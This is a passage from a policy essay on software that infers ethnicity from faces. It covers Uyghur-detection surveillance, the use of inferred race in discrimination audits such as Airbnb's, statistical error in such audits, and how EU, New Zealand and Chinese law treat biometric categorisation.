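Sellers often say that they only supply products. Nvidia, whose chips powered the system in the Huawei test, told IPVM that it has no control over the "downstream sale of its products". That is reasonable for a maker of chips that could also run a hospital scanner, but it is a poor excuse for a company whose software has a field for Uyghurs, because the field shows what the buyer wants to find.

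Hikvision hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, to review its conduct. According to The China Project, Prosper told an audience of Hikvision's partners that the company's contracts with Xinjiang police targeted Uyghurs and that this was a problem. He still said he was comfortable with his conclusion, and a company statement implied that he had found no knowing abuse.

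A company cannot easily keep its products from certain buyers, because intermediaries can resell them. IBM says it has prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. Kang reports that Chinese agents sold IBM's police analysis software to police in Xinjiang during the 2010s, though IBM says it has no record of such sales. The Chengmai contract also specified Hikvision products but was not awarded directly to Hikvision.

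There is a good reason to let governments decide whether these systems can be sold, instead of leaving it to each company's conscience. A seller may argue that refusing an order would change nothing because a rival would take it. This may be true of each sale taken separately, in which case the sale adds almost no harm. But every rival can make the same argument, just as a legislature that considers overlapping racist practices one at a time can find a reason to keep each of them. A rule that binds all sellers removes this excuse.

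### Export controls or a wider ban

The United States has restricted sales of American technology to Hikvision, Megvii and several others since 2019. Wang's *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist* reports that it later added five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang to the blacklist and confirmed that protecting human rights worldwide is a reason for listing a company. American regulators also widened their import bans in June 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026). Import bans keep equipment out of the United States but leave Chinese police free to buy it. They may still put pressure on companies that want foreign customers. Dahua gave no reason for cancelling contracts in Xinjiang, but Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts* suggests that overseas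 ambitions may have been a motive.

Export controls have gaps too. According to Kang, an American ban on selling police equipment to China, imposed after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, does not cover newer technologies or general-purpose products that police can use. Kondi finds that controls on named foreign manufacturers matter less as China's own industry grows, and recommends further measures aimed at distributors and end users.

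Opponents of a complete ban can accept everything above and still argue that it counts against certain buyers and purposes rather than all ethnic inference. A European ban on all uses would prevent a European researcher from checking whether an image generator leaves out Black faces, while police in Henan could still buy software made in Hangzhou. Export controls and a ban on state use would more directly address what is wrong in Xinjiang.

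Supporters of a wider ban can answer that a state intent on oppressing a minority won't ban itself from using the software, so the only hope is to stop companies from making it. This argument was more convincing when ethnic classifiers were hard to build. In 2021 Healy thought a Uyghur classifier would need thousands of hand-labelled faces and probably thousands of hours of work. General-purpose models have since made the job much easier, as Sony and colleagues' simple classifiers show. Police also have substitutes that a ban on biometric inference wouldn't cover. Researchers writing in The Strategist found that the Chinese government is funding language models in Uyghur and Tibetan to monitor what people say online.

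A better argument for covering private companies is that the police can use their labels. Healy describes an Alibaba service that could flag Uyghur faces in pictures posted online. The company offered it for content moderation, which websites do themselves. If a law banned only the state from inferring ethnicity, the police could ask a website for the labels it already had. The ban would therefore also have to forbid officials from buying, requesting or using ethnic labels made by others.

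## Using inferred ethnicity to find and correct discrimination

A ban that covered private companies as well as the police would also stop people from using ethnic inference to look for discrimination. This use is the strongest argument for permitting ethnic inference. Risse and Zeckhauser blame most of the harm of profiling on background injustice, and would rather governments spent money on eradicating racism than on searching everyone. But governments can't easily eradicate racism in lending or housing without knowing where it occurs, and the organisations that make these decisions often have no record of people's ethnicity.

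American law is one reason companies may lack data on race. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out that American lenders must not discriminate by race, but generally may not ask applicants their race unless the loan is a mortgage. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include Apple, explains in *Eyes Off My Data* that collecting such data in other industries leads to disputes over privacy and regulation. It also reports that companies' lawyers usually advise against collecting the data unless the law requires it.

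A bias audit avoids most of the objections to profiling. The auditor labels everyone in the sample, so no group bears an extra burden, and the labels don't affect how those people are treated. Mogensen's fairness principle doesn't apply, because the auditor makes no judgement about what anyone deserves.

### An audit from start to finish

An auditor chooses an outcome, such as whether a lender approves a loan, and collects the decisions for a large sample of people. The auditor then labels each person's ethnicity and compares approval rates between groups. An auditor who finds a gap knows where to look for a cause, but the gap doesn't prove that the lender discriminates, since the groups may differ in income or debts. After the lender makes a change, the auditor can measure the gap again.

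The holiday-rental company Airbnb began one of the best-documented audits in 2020, after Black travellers complained that hosts were turning them away. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, describe the design. Hosts react to what they see, so the audit measures perceived race, meaning the race that a stranger assigns to a guest from a photograph and a first name. It has six steps:

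1. Airbnb counts how many of each American guest's requests hosts accepted and rejected.
2. It blurs the counts until several guests share each combination. Two guests with one and two rejections might both get 1.5. It drops guests whose counts are too unusual to blur.
3. It gives each guest a random number, discards the link to the account, and sends the photographs and first names to an outside partner, encrypted so that only the partner can open them.
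4. People working for the partner label each guest's race and return the labels with the random numbers.
5. Airbnb joins the labels to the counts. If all the guests who share a combination have the same label, it changes one label at random, so that nobody can work out a guest's label from the counts.
6. It compares the groups' acceptance rates. The system deletes the stored data after 30 days.

The privacy measures made the audit less precise. In simulations, they raised the smallest effect it could reliably detect by up to 20%, which a larger sample could offset.

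Airbnb published its first results in 2022, from a random sample of 750,000 booking requests made the year before. Guests perceived as Black got the booking they wanted 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. In 2018 Airbnb had stopped showing hosts a guest's photograph until they accepted the booking, but according to the audit this had closed only about a fifth of the gap. Airbnb then made more guests eligible for instant booking, which doesn't need the host's approval, and made it easier for guests to collect reviews, because Black guests had fewer.

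Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that 94.8% of Black guests' booking requests succeeded in 2023, compared with 96.2% of white guests'. The gap had narrowed from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4. The relative difference in failure rates fell less, with Black guests' requests 46% more likely to fail than white guests' in 2021 and 37% more likely in 2023. Most of the narrowing in percentage points came from booking becoming easier for everybody. Airbnb attributes the narrowing only partly to its own changes, and the published figures don't separate their effect from other causes.

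This audit is good evidence that labels help, but weaker evidence for letting software infer ethnicity, because people assigned the labels. Basu and colleagues did not let the partner use software, partly because they thought software that reads race from faces needed more scrutiny from civil rights and privacy groups. The main advantage of software is its lower cost. Nobody could have paid people to label the 200 million images that Girrbach and colleagues examined.

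### Names and addresses instead of faces

Most American audits of lending infer race without looking at anybody. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people with a given surname in the census and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(group, given surname and area) = P(group, given surname) × P(area, given group) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

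Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and that one in every 10,000 Black Americans and three in every 10,000 white Americans live in a certain area. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate of living in the area gives a ratio of 0.6 to 1.2, so someone with that surname in that area has a one-in-three chance of being Black. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group, which is false when relatives live near each other.

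The method uses no bodily data, so a ban on biometric categorisation wouldn't affect it. If it worked well enough, auditors would have little need to infer ethnicity from faces. But many Black and white Americans share surnames, largely as a legacy of slavery. Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names. Among 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, it correctly labelled only 65% of those who called themselves Black, and labelled most of the other 35% white.

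Photographs can predict a person's race more accurately than surnames and addresses. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, trained a classifier on photographs of company founders whose race they knew, applied it to small-business owners' LinkedIn photographs, and checked the output by hand. Among borrowers who had stated their own race, the correlation between being labelled Black and identifying as Black was 0.87 when the label came from photographs and 0.52 when it came from surnames and addresses.

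Greenwald and colleagues compared approval rates for about 12,000 people who had applied through an online loan marketplace. Black applicants' approval rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than other applicants' when race was inferred from surnames and addresses, but 2.3 points lower when it was inferred from photographs. A regulator relying on surnames and addresses would have missed more than two-fifths of the gap found with photographs. This is the best evidence here that a ban on facial inference would make discrimination harder to find. However, they could only study applicants whose LinkedIn profiles they could match, and those applicants had presumably posted their photographs to find work or customers.

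### How wrong labels distort the gap

Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from groups A and B, and approves 80% of A and 60% of B. An auditor's software mislabels 10% of each group, and its errors are unrelated to who gets a loan. The people labelled A are 90% A and 10% B, so their approval rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%. The rate for people labelled B is 62%. The auditor measures a gap of 16 points instead of the true 20, because each labelled group includes some members of the other.

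When mistakes are unrelated to the outcome,

measured gap = true gap × (share of A labels that are correct + share of B labels that are correct − 1)

In the example, this is 20 × (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 16. The measured gap shrinks much more when the minority is small. If B made up only 10% of applicants, half the people the same software labelled B would actually be A, and the measured gap would be less than 10 points.

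An auditor who knows the error rates can undo this by dividing the measured gap by the figure in brackets. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann developed a related correction for audits of who sees an online advertisement in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024). Without it, auditors could miss a real difference between groups when the sample or the difference was small.

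Mistakes that are related to the outcome are more dangerous. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each group, and the software always mislabels ten of each:

| Whom the software mislabels | Measured rate for A | Measured rate for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| People unrelated to the outcome | 78% | 62% | 16 points |
| Rejected members of A and approved members of B | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
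| Approved members of A and rejected members of B | 70% | 70% | None |

The software is 90% accurate in each of the last three rows, yet the gap measured by the audit can be twice the real one or zero. An accuracy figure alone therefore does not show that an audit is reliable.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains how inferring ethnicity from addresses can make an auditor overestimate the gap in loan approval rates between two groups, A and B. In its example, 70 members of A and 30 of B live in a rich neighbourhood, where the lender approves everyone. Another 30 members of A and 70 of B live in a poor neighbourhood, where the lender rejects everyone. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group in their neighbourhood will report rates of 100% and 0%, because the approved members of B are counted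 as A and the rejected members of A are counted as B.

Chen and colleagues also tested labels based on addresses alone against about 17 million mortgage applications that recorded race. Assigning each applicant to a single group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while counting applicants fractionally, for example as 0.7 Black and 0.3 white, understated them. These errors matter to lenders as well as to minorities. American regulators relied on surnames and addresses in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics objected that the method exaggerates disparities.

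Using inferred race can overstate one disparity and understate another in the same data. Xin and colleagues matched North Carolina voters to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of their age, sex and postcode. Using voters' stated race, they found that Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters, and Asian voters $2.04 higher. When they used inferred race instead, the gap for Black voters grew to $3.42 and the gap for Asian voters shrank to $1.77.

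Statisticians can sometimes correct for this. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) presents a method that uses surnames and reduced errors by up to 84% in estimates of racial differences in party registration. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025), whose authors work for or with a software vendor, presents a similar method. On mortgage data from Los Angeles, it cut the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2.

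These corrections assume that a surname has no effect on the outcome among people of the same race. They could fail where a lender treats people worse for having a foreign-sounding name, which is discrimination an auditor would want to catch. The corresponding assumption for faces is even less plausible. Yucer, Tektas and colleagues (2021) note in *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes* that many studies find that people who look more typical of their racial group suffer worse outcomes than others in it. A classifier is presumably also most likely to mislabel those who look less typical.

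Finding out the true ethnicity of a small sample is safer. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) tested a method that uses true labels for 1,500 people out of 150,000 to calculate upper and lower limits for the gap between groups. If even a small sample is impossible, an audit using inferred ethnicity may still show which group does worse. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race was unreliable for measuring the size of disparities but potentially useful for identifying their direction.

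### Alternatives to inferring ethnicity from faces

Asking people their ethnicity is the most direct alternative, and it lets them refuse. But the people who answer may not be typical. In the lending example, suppose half of the approved applicants answer but only a quarter of the rejected applicants do. The measured approval rates would be 89% and 75%, a gap of 14 points, which is further from the true gap than the estimate from software with random errors. Asking before the decision would avoid this particular problem, though applicants might worry that their answer could count against them. Chen and colleagues note that American lenders may ask applicants to answer voluntarily if they use the answers only to check compliance.

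Auditors of face recognition can label visible features instead of ethnicity. Yucer and colleagues labelled skin type, eyelids, nose, lips, and hair colour and type. One annotator labelled 11,654 people in 12 days. In one test, a system had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. It was right 88.3% of the time for people with monolid eyes, which are common in East Asia, 89.9% for people with the third-darkest of six skin types, and 93.8% for people with the darkest. An audit based only on skin tone would have missed the lower accuracy for people with monolid eyes. Auditors can use feature labels to test face software, but not to find out whether a bank treats an ethnic group worse.

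Companies can also calculate totals without letting anyone see individual labels. Apple did this to check whether people had trouble adding identity cards to their iPhones. Users chose whether to take part, their phones did the analysis, and Apple kept the data for no more than 90 days. Apple also used differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the totals reveal almost nothing about any one person. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes a LinkedIn system that combines members' own answers with estimates. The system splits the calculation between two parties so that neither can connect a member's identity with both the race estimate and the test data.

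Meta uses estimates of race to correct disparities as well as measure them. After a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, it began adjusting who sees advertisements for housing, jobs and credit. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the system estimates the racial make-up of an advertisement's audience from batches of surnames and postcodes, adds noise, and then clears the batch.

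| Method | Accuracy | Consent | Risk of reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from faces | Can be high, but errors may follow how people are treated | Often none | High if anyone keeps the labels or photographs |
| Inference from names and addresses | Poor for Black Americans | Often none | High, since any customer list will do |
| Voluntary self-report | Best for how people identify, if enough answer | Yes | High if the company stores answers with accounts |
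| Skin-tone or feature scales | Good for testing face software only | Depends on who supplied the photographs | Lower, though features hint at ethnicity |
| Private aggregate statistics | No better than the labels used, with added noise | Depends on where the labels come from | Low if nobody can recover individual labels |

In lending or employment, an organisation could often avoid facial inference by asking people to volunteer their ethnicity and publishing only totals that protect their privacy. The case for facial inference is strongest where appearance is the subject, as in Mucher and colleagues' audit of image generators. AI-generated people can't report their ethnicity and have no names or addresses to infer it from, and labelling them exposes nobody. There is also a reasonable case for facial inference where the people making decisions see a face, as Airbnb's hosts once did, but the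 auditor should then explain why human labellers wouldn't be adequate.

### Whether audits spread the tool

Opponents of an exception for audits fear that it would make ethnic inference seem normal. Once a company has the software, its marketing department may find other uses for it, and the stored labels can be sold to people who have no interest in fairness. Partnership on AI counts the expansion of surveillance among the risks of collecting ethnic data to make systems fairer. It also warns that measuring bias can distract from whether anyone should use a system at all. For example, showing that an alarm that detects Uyghurs is equally accurate for men and women would not justify using it.

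Airbnb addresses much of the worry about labels by making them hard for staff to match to accounts, deleting the data after 30 days and publishing only percentages. Basu and colleagues aimed to ensure that someone who stole the data could not target people by race much more easily than with the photographs and first names alone. That standard is sensible because it focuses on the risk the audit adds. Developers can also avoid labelling users. *InclusiveFaceNet* (Ryu, Adam and Mitchell, 2018) used what a model had learned about race from public figures to improve a smile detector that did not infer its users' race, though accuracy rose only from 90.6% to 91.0%.

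These safeguards protect people against thieves and careless staff. They offer less protection if a company changes its policy or a government orders it to label the photographs again. But forbidding audits would remove little of that danger, which exists wherever an organisation holds photographs, because general-purpose models can already infer ethnicity.

The worry about normalisation is harder to answer, because deleting data doesn't change what people have got used to. The risk depends largely on what the law allows. The EU's ban on some biometric categorisation still allows datasets to be labelled, which is much narrower than letting companies label customers as they walk in. If an outside auditor returns only totals, a company's marketing department has no individual labels to use.

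An exception may also produce few audits unless somebody demands them. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) draws on 35 interviews about how American lenders test for discrimination, and finds that lenders have basic testing practices largely absent from other industries. The main reason is that regulators examine lenders. Companies that nobody examines have less reason to look for discrimination, particularly since finding it could expose them to lawsuits.

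## What existing laws forbid and what they allow

Legislators in Europe and New Zealand have tried to stop organisations from labelling people by ethnicity while still allowing the audits that depend on such labels. The European Union passed what most people call a ban, while New Zealand wrote a code with tests of necessity and proportionality. The two are more similar than they sound, because the European ban has exceptions and the New Zealand code begins by forbidding ethnic inference. China proposed its own rule in 2023 but dropped it from the final text.

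### The European ban

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sorts systems by how much risk they pose. Article 5 prohibits the practices that legislators found unacceptable, and Article 5(1)(g) covers biometric categorisation. It has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban applies only if five conditions hold together:

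1. Someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. It is a biometric categorisation system.
3. It categorises people individually.
4. It does so on the basis of their biometric data.
5. Its aim is to work out one of a short list of sensitive characteristics: race, religion or philosophical belief, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life.

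The Commission's reading isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

These conditions cover selling and using a system, so both a vendor and its customer can break the law. They don't cover building one. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university can therefore train a race classifier to study image collections, but a company that sold the classifier to shops for labelling customers would break the ban. The Act also doesn't apply to systems used only for national security or defence, so it largely exempts Europe's intelligence agencies.

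According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine for breaching a ban in Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a retail group that takes €1 billion a year could be fined up to €70 million.

The AI Act avoids a problem that the Tony Blair Institute saw in EU data protection law, where the definition of biometric data requires unique identification. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the Act omits this requirement so that it can cover systems that sort people without identifying them.

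The ban does not cover labels based on non-biometric evidence. The European Commission excludes sorting people by their social media activity, or by clothes and accessories such as scarves and crosses. A camera that counts headscarves is therefore not a biometric categorisation system, although one can infer a good deal about religion from the count.

### Features that belong to another service

The Act's definition of biometric categorisation excludes features that are both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. A feature is ancillary only if technical reasons prevent people from using it without the main service, and a company can't add it to a service to get around the Act.

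The European Commission thinks this exception could cover filters that let online shoppers preview a product on their own face, and photo filters on social networks. It contrasts them with a platform that guesses its users' political views from their photographs to send them political messages. The guessing might be ancillary to the advertising, but it isn't strictly necessary for any technical reason, so the ban applies. By the same reasoning, a shop couldn't escape the ban by describing race inference as part of its advertising screens.

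### Counting a crowd one face at a time

The ban applies only when a system categorises people individually. A vendor might therefore argue that the ban doesn't cover software that reports only that 20% of Saturday's visitors were Black, because that figure describes a crowd.

Lawyers disagree about this argument. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats "attribute estimation", the use of bodily features to estimate traits such as age, gender and ethnicity, as an example of group analysis that the ban doesn't cover. But the European Commission lists the same technique, which it also calls "count demographics", under individual categorisation. It puts outside the ban only systems that categorise a whole group "without looking at the individual". The think tank appears to have misread the passage.

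The Commission's position also fits the technology better. Software that counts visitors by race normally finds each face, labels it, and adds up the labels. The system has still categorised each person even if the separate labels are deleted afterwards. The Commission draws a similar line for emotion recognition. A system that measures the general noise and mood at a football match doesn't infer anyone's emotions, but one that looks for many angry faces may.

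The exception could still matter for newer software. Someone could give a general-purpose model a photograph of a crowd and ask for a rough ethnic breakdown, without detecting or labelling any single face. It is hard to say whether the model would be "looking at the individual", since its developers can't easily tell how it reaches the answer.

### Race, ethnic origin and skin colour

A bigger uncertainty is whether Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act covers inferences about ethnicity. The article mentions race but not ethnic origin, whereas EU data protection law gives special protection to data about "racial or ethnic origin".

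In its 2026 draft, the European Commission compares the two lists and concludes that the ban covers race, while ethnic origin remains among the attributes that make a system "high-risk", which means lawful under the Act if the provider and user meet certain requirements. Its example of a high-risk rather than prohibited system is a set of airport cameras that infer passengers' characteristics, "e.g., ethnic origin", to build passenger profiles or support operational measures.

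If the Commission keeps this reading, the ban will be much narrower than it seems. Uyghurs are an ethnic group, so a European police force could argue that an alarm for detecting them was high-risk rather than banned. But the Chinese company Tiandy listed "the Uyghurs" as a value for race, which might bring the same alarm under the ban. Similar confusion could arise with most classifiers. The four categories that Khan and Fu found in common use are recognisably racial, but the seven that Girrbach and colleagues used mix race and ethnicity. A vendor shouldn't be able to make a product lawful by changing a label from "race" to "ethnicity".

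There are reasonable arguments for both a narrow and a broad reading of the ban. Legislators knew the longer phrase and chose the shorter one, and courts tend to interpret rules narrowly when breaking them carries heavy fines. But the European Commission justified the ban in 2025 by the threat to human dignity and the risk of discrimination, which are the same whether a system labels someone "Black" or "Somali". One of the Commission's 2025 examples also suggests a broader meaning. It says that the exception for labelling datasets allows developers to add labels that help them avoid disadvantaging "a member of an ethnic group" in recruitment. Ethnic labels would hardly need an exception if the ban didn't cover them.

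The draft was open for comments until July 2026. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy, reported that the Commission intended to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

The European Commission says that a system claiming to deduce race from a voice is prohibited, but that systems sorting people by skin or eye colour, or analysing crime victims' DNA to learn about their origin, are not. This lets auditors test face software on different skin tones without labelling anyone's race, as Yucer and colleagues did. It also gives companies an obvious substitute for race. A shop that recorded skin colour to work out which customers were Black would probably still break the ban, because the ban depends on a system's aim, but that aim would be hard to prove.

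The European Commission gives the example of police searching footage for a suspect whom witnesses described as a thin woman in her mid-thirties with light skin, dark hair and brown eyes. It treats this as biometric categorisation, but the ban doesn't prevent it because the software sorts people by appearance and not by race. This result is close to Mogensen's view that matching a witness's description is fair in a way that targeting a group with a high crime rate isn't.

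The same draft mentions voice analysis, similar to Germany's dialect software, that checks which region an asylum seeker comes from. The Commission says this is not remote identification, but refers readers to the high-risk rules on categorisation and migration. The software's legal status remains unclear because region of origin is not race and not quite ethnic origin.

### What the exception for datasets allows

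Article 5(1)(g) ends with an exception. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering biometric datasets, such as images, that somebody acquired lawfully.

The European Commission explains that developers may need labels to check that a dataset represents every demographic group equally, since a system trained on biased data can reproduce the bias. It adds that the Act's rules on data quality may require such labelling. The exception therefore protects much of what auditors do. It would plausibly cover the labelling in an audit like Airbnb's if the company held the photographs lawfully, although the Commission's explanation is mostly about data for training AI systems.

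But the text exempts "any" labelling or filtering of a lawfully acquired dataset, without mentioning a purpose, so a shop might record its visitors, save the footage and call it a dataset. A court would probably resist this reading, because the exception would then allow almost everything that the ban forbids. The shop would also have to show that it had collected the footage lawfully, which is difficult if it did so to label people by race.

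The exception is even less clear for the police. It ends with the phrase "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which, read on its own, could exempt all police categorisation, including live alerts on a street. The European Commission reads the phrase more narrowly, as allowing police to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. Its examples, none of which involves race, concern images of child sexual abuse, where investigators might sort victims by age or eye colour, or compare the markings on abusers' hands.

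On the narrow reading, police could not run a live ethnic alarm, but they might be able to filter stored footage by race. The EU's directive on data protection in law enforcement limits what they could do next, because it forbids profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as race or ethnic origin. So the exception removes one obstacle to police profiling without making it lawful. But the exception may still be widest for the police, and most of the critics have police use of race in mind.

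### High-risk rules and data protection

A system that infers ethnic origin but isn't covered by the ban must still comply with the rules for high-risk systems, which include human oversight and monitoring. The Act originally scheduled these rules for 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for this category.

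Providers can also decide for themselves that some systems aren't high-risk. According to the European Commission, such a system must perform only a narrow or preparatory task and must not profile anybody. Profiling means evaluating personal aspects such as behaviour, interests or reliability, so simply classifying people by age, sex or height isn't necessarily profiling. A vendor of visitor counters might argue that the same is true of classifying them by ethnicity. The vendor would have to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities could overrule and fine it.

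The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies regardless of the AI Act. It forbids organisations from processing data about racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that European data protection authorities also count inferences as sensitive data, so a guess about someone's ethnicity can fall under the rule even if the person never disclosed it.

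Explicit consent can make processing lawful under the GDPR, but the ban in Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has no exception for consent. The AI Act also provides that it does not affect the GDPR. The think tank sees a possible conflict and asks for more guidance. The European Commission holds that the ban narrows what organisations may do. This seems right, because an exception to the GDPR's prohibition doesn't create a right to do what the AI Act bans.

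European data protection authorities had wanted a simpler and much wider rule. In 2021, the Future of Privacy Forum recounts, they called for a general ban on using AI to recognise human features automatically in publicly accessible spaces, including faces, voices, fingerprints, DNA and the way people walk. The ban would have applied regardless of whether a camera inferred race or ethnic origin, or whether it analysed individuals. But it would also have stopped cameras that estimate a customer's age at a till, and much police identification.

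### What the 2026 amendments changed

The AI Act's ban on inferring race remains after the EU revised the Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added prohibitions, effective 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, this increased the number of prohibited practices in Article 5 from eight to ten and rolled back nothing already in force. The Act requires a continuing review of the whole article.

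The new prohibitions show how legislators could have dealt with general-purpose models in Article 5(1)(g). They apply to providers whose systems are intended to produce the forbidden images, and also to providers whose systems foreseeably and reproducibly do so without adequate safeguards, such as training the model to refuse. Article 5(1)(g) has no similar wording. A shop that uses a general-purpose model to infer its customers' race breaks the ban, but the article doesn't expressly require the developer to make the model refuse.

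The amendment also made audits easier. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, in exceptional cases, to find and correct bias. The European Union has extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. One of its examples is a tool that scores applications for public permits and could keep some groups from getting services. The processing must still be strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. National Law Review reports that data protection authorities asked for these limits in January 2026, when the change was still a proposal.

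An auditor needs both the dataset exception, which lifts the AI Act's ban on inferring race, and the permission to correct bias, which provides a legal basis for handling the resulting data. A company that has only one of them can still be breaking the law.

### New Zealand's code

New Zealand reached a similar position from the opposite starting point. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) applies to biometric processing by "agencies", which in New Zealand privacy law include businesses as well as public bodies. It has covered new systems since 3 November 2025 and older ones since 3 August 2026. The Commissioner must begin a review by 3 November 2028.

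Rule 1 contains the kind of tests that people expect from conditional permission. An agency may collect biometric information only if all of these are true:

- The processing serves a lawful purpose connected with the agency's work.
- It is effective, and no alternative with less privacy risk would reasonably work as well.
- The agency has put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The agency reasonably believes that the processing is proportionate to its likely effects on people, having considered its cultural effects on Māori, the country's indigenous people.

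Under the proportionality test, a public benefit or a clear benefit to the people concerned must outweigh the privacy risk, while a private benefit to the agency must outweigh it "to a substantial degree". The definition of privacy risk includes several dangers of automated profiling, such as error rates that differ between ethnic groups, people being deterred from exercising their rights, and later use of the information for new purposes.

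For ethnic inference, however, passing these tests is not enough. Rule 10(5) forbids agencies to use biometric information for categorisation at all unless a listed exception applies. One exception covers age and any demographic category that isn't a prohibited ground of discrimination under the Human Rights Act 1993. Ethnic origin is a prohibited ground, as are race and colour, so an agency that wants to infer ethnicity needs one of three other exceptions. It must reasonably believe that the use is

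- necessary to help someone with accessibility, meaning barriers that disabled people face;
- necessary to prevent or lessen a serious threat to public health or safety, or to someone's life or health; or
- for statistics or research, with ethical oversight and approval, and without publishing anything that could identify the person.

The code lets an agency infer health information if the person expressly authorises it, but it has no such exception for ethnicity. Its definition of categorisation excludes features of consumer products that only give people their own information or entertain them. An app that guessed its user's ancestry from a selfie for fun might therefore be lawful, as long as the company did nothing else with the result.

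The code's exemptions for police may be narrower than Europe's. Police may reuse biometric information for other purposes when this is necessary to detect or prosecute offences, but the ban on categorisation still applies, so they can infer ethnicity only if they show a serious threat or meet another listed exception. Intelligence and security agencies are exempt from the ban. The code doesn't apply to health agencies when the biometric information is health information.

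The code also has gaps. It regulates the agency that processes the information, so a vendor can sell software with an ethnicity function without breaching the code. Researchers and statisticians don't have to tell people they are collecting the information, as long as they don't publish it in a form that identifies anyone. Ethical approval offers some protection, but people whose faces were used in such a study might never know. Risse and Zeckhauser would find that hard to reconcile with their demand for public explanation.

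### The clause that China dropped

China's internet regulator published draft rules on facial recognition in August 2023. As Global Times' *China mulls first nationwide comprehensive guidelines for use of facial recognition technology* reported, the draft forbade anyone to use the technology to analyse sensitive information such as race, ethnicity, religion, health or social class. It made exceptions for people who consented, for national security and public safety, and for emergencies that threatened life, health or property.

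The exceptions were so wide that Conventus Law's *China facing the future Chinese regulators grapple with facial recognition technology* described the clause as restricting profiling but not prohibiting it. Mendoza (2023), in *China wants to limit facial recognition use, with exceptions*, found that the draft was aimed at the private sector and left national security uses unrestricted. Police who run Uyghur alarms say they are fighting terrorism, so the clause would probably not have affected them, though it might have restrained shops, landlords and websites.

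The final rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), don't contain the clause, and none of their 20 articles mentions race or ethnicity. They took effect on 1 June 2025. The Administration issued them jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, which also drafted the guideline with the values "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur". Gong and Luo's *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China?* (2025) says that the final version redefined the scope and removed several detailed provisions, but it doesn't explain why this clause was removed.

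The rules' new scope matters as much as the missing clause. The Cyberspace Administration of China defines facial recognition as technology that uses facial information "to distinguish an individual's identity". Software that labels a face as Uyghur without identifying the person may fall outside that definition, and so outside the rules. The rules also exempt research and algorithm training, so they don't stop a company from using faces to train an ethnic classifier.

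Where the rules do apply, their written requirements are fairly demanding. Users must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need, and must assess the effects on people beforehand. Cameras in public spaces must be necessary for public security and have clear signs. An organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the authorities.

Other Chinese laws protect facial information. Gong and Luo describe a case against a property company that scanned the faces of visitors to its site. The company had put up signs, but the authorities found that it had not clearly stated its true purpose or obtained consent. The case was not about ethnicity, but Chinese regulators are evidently willing to act against private companies.

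### One camera under three sets of rules

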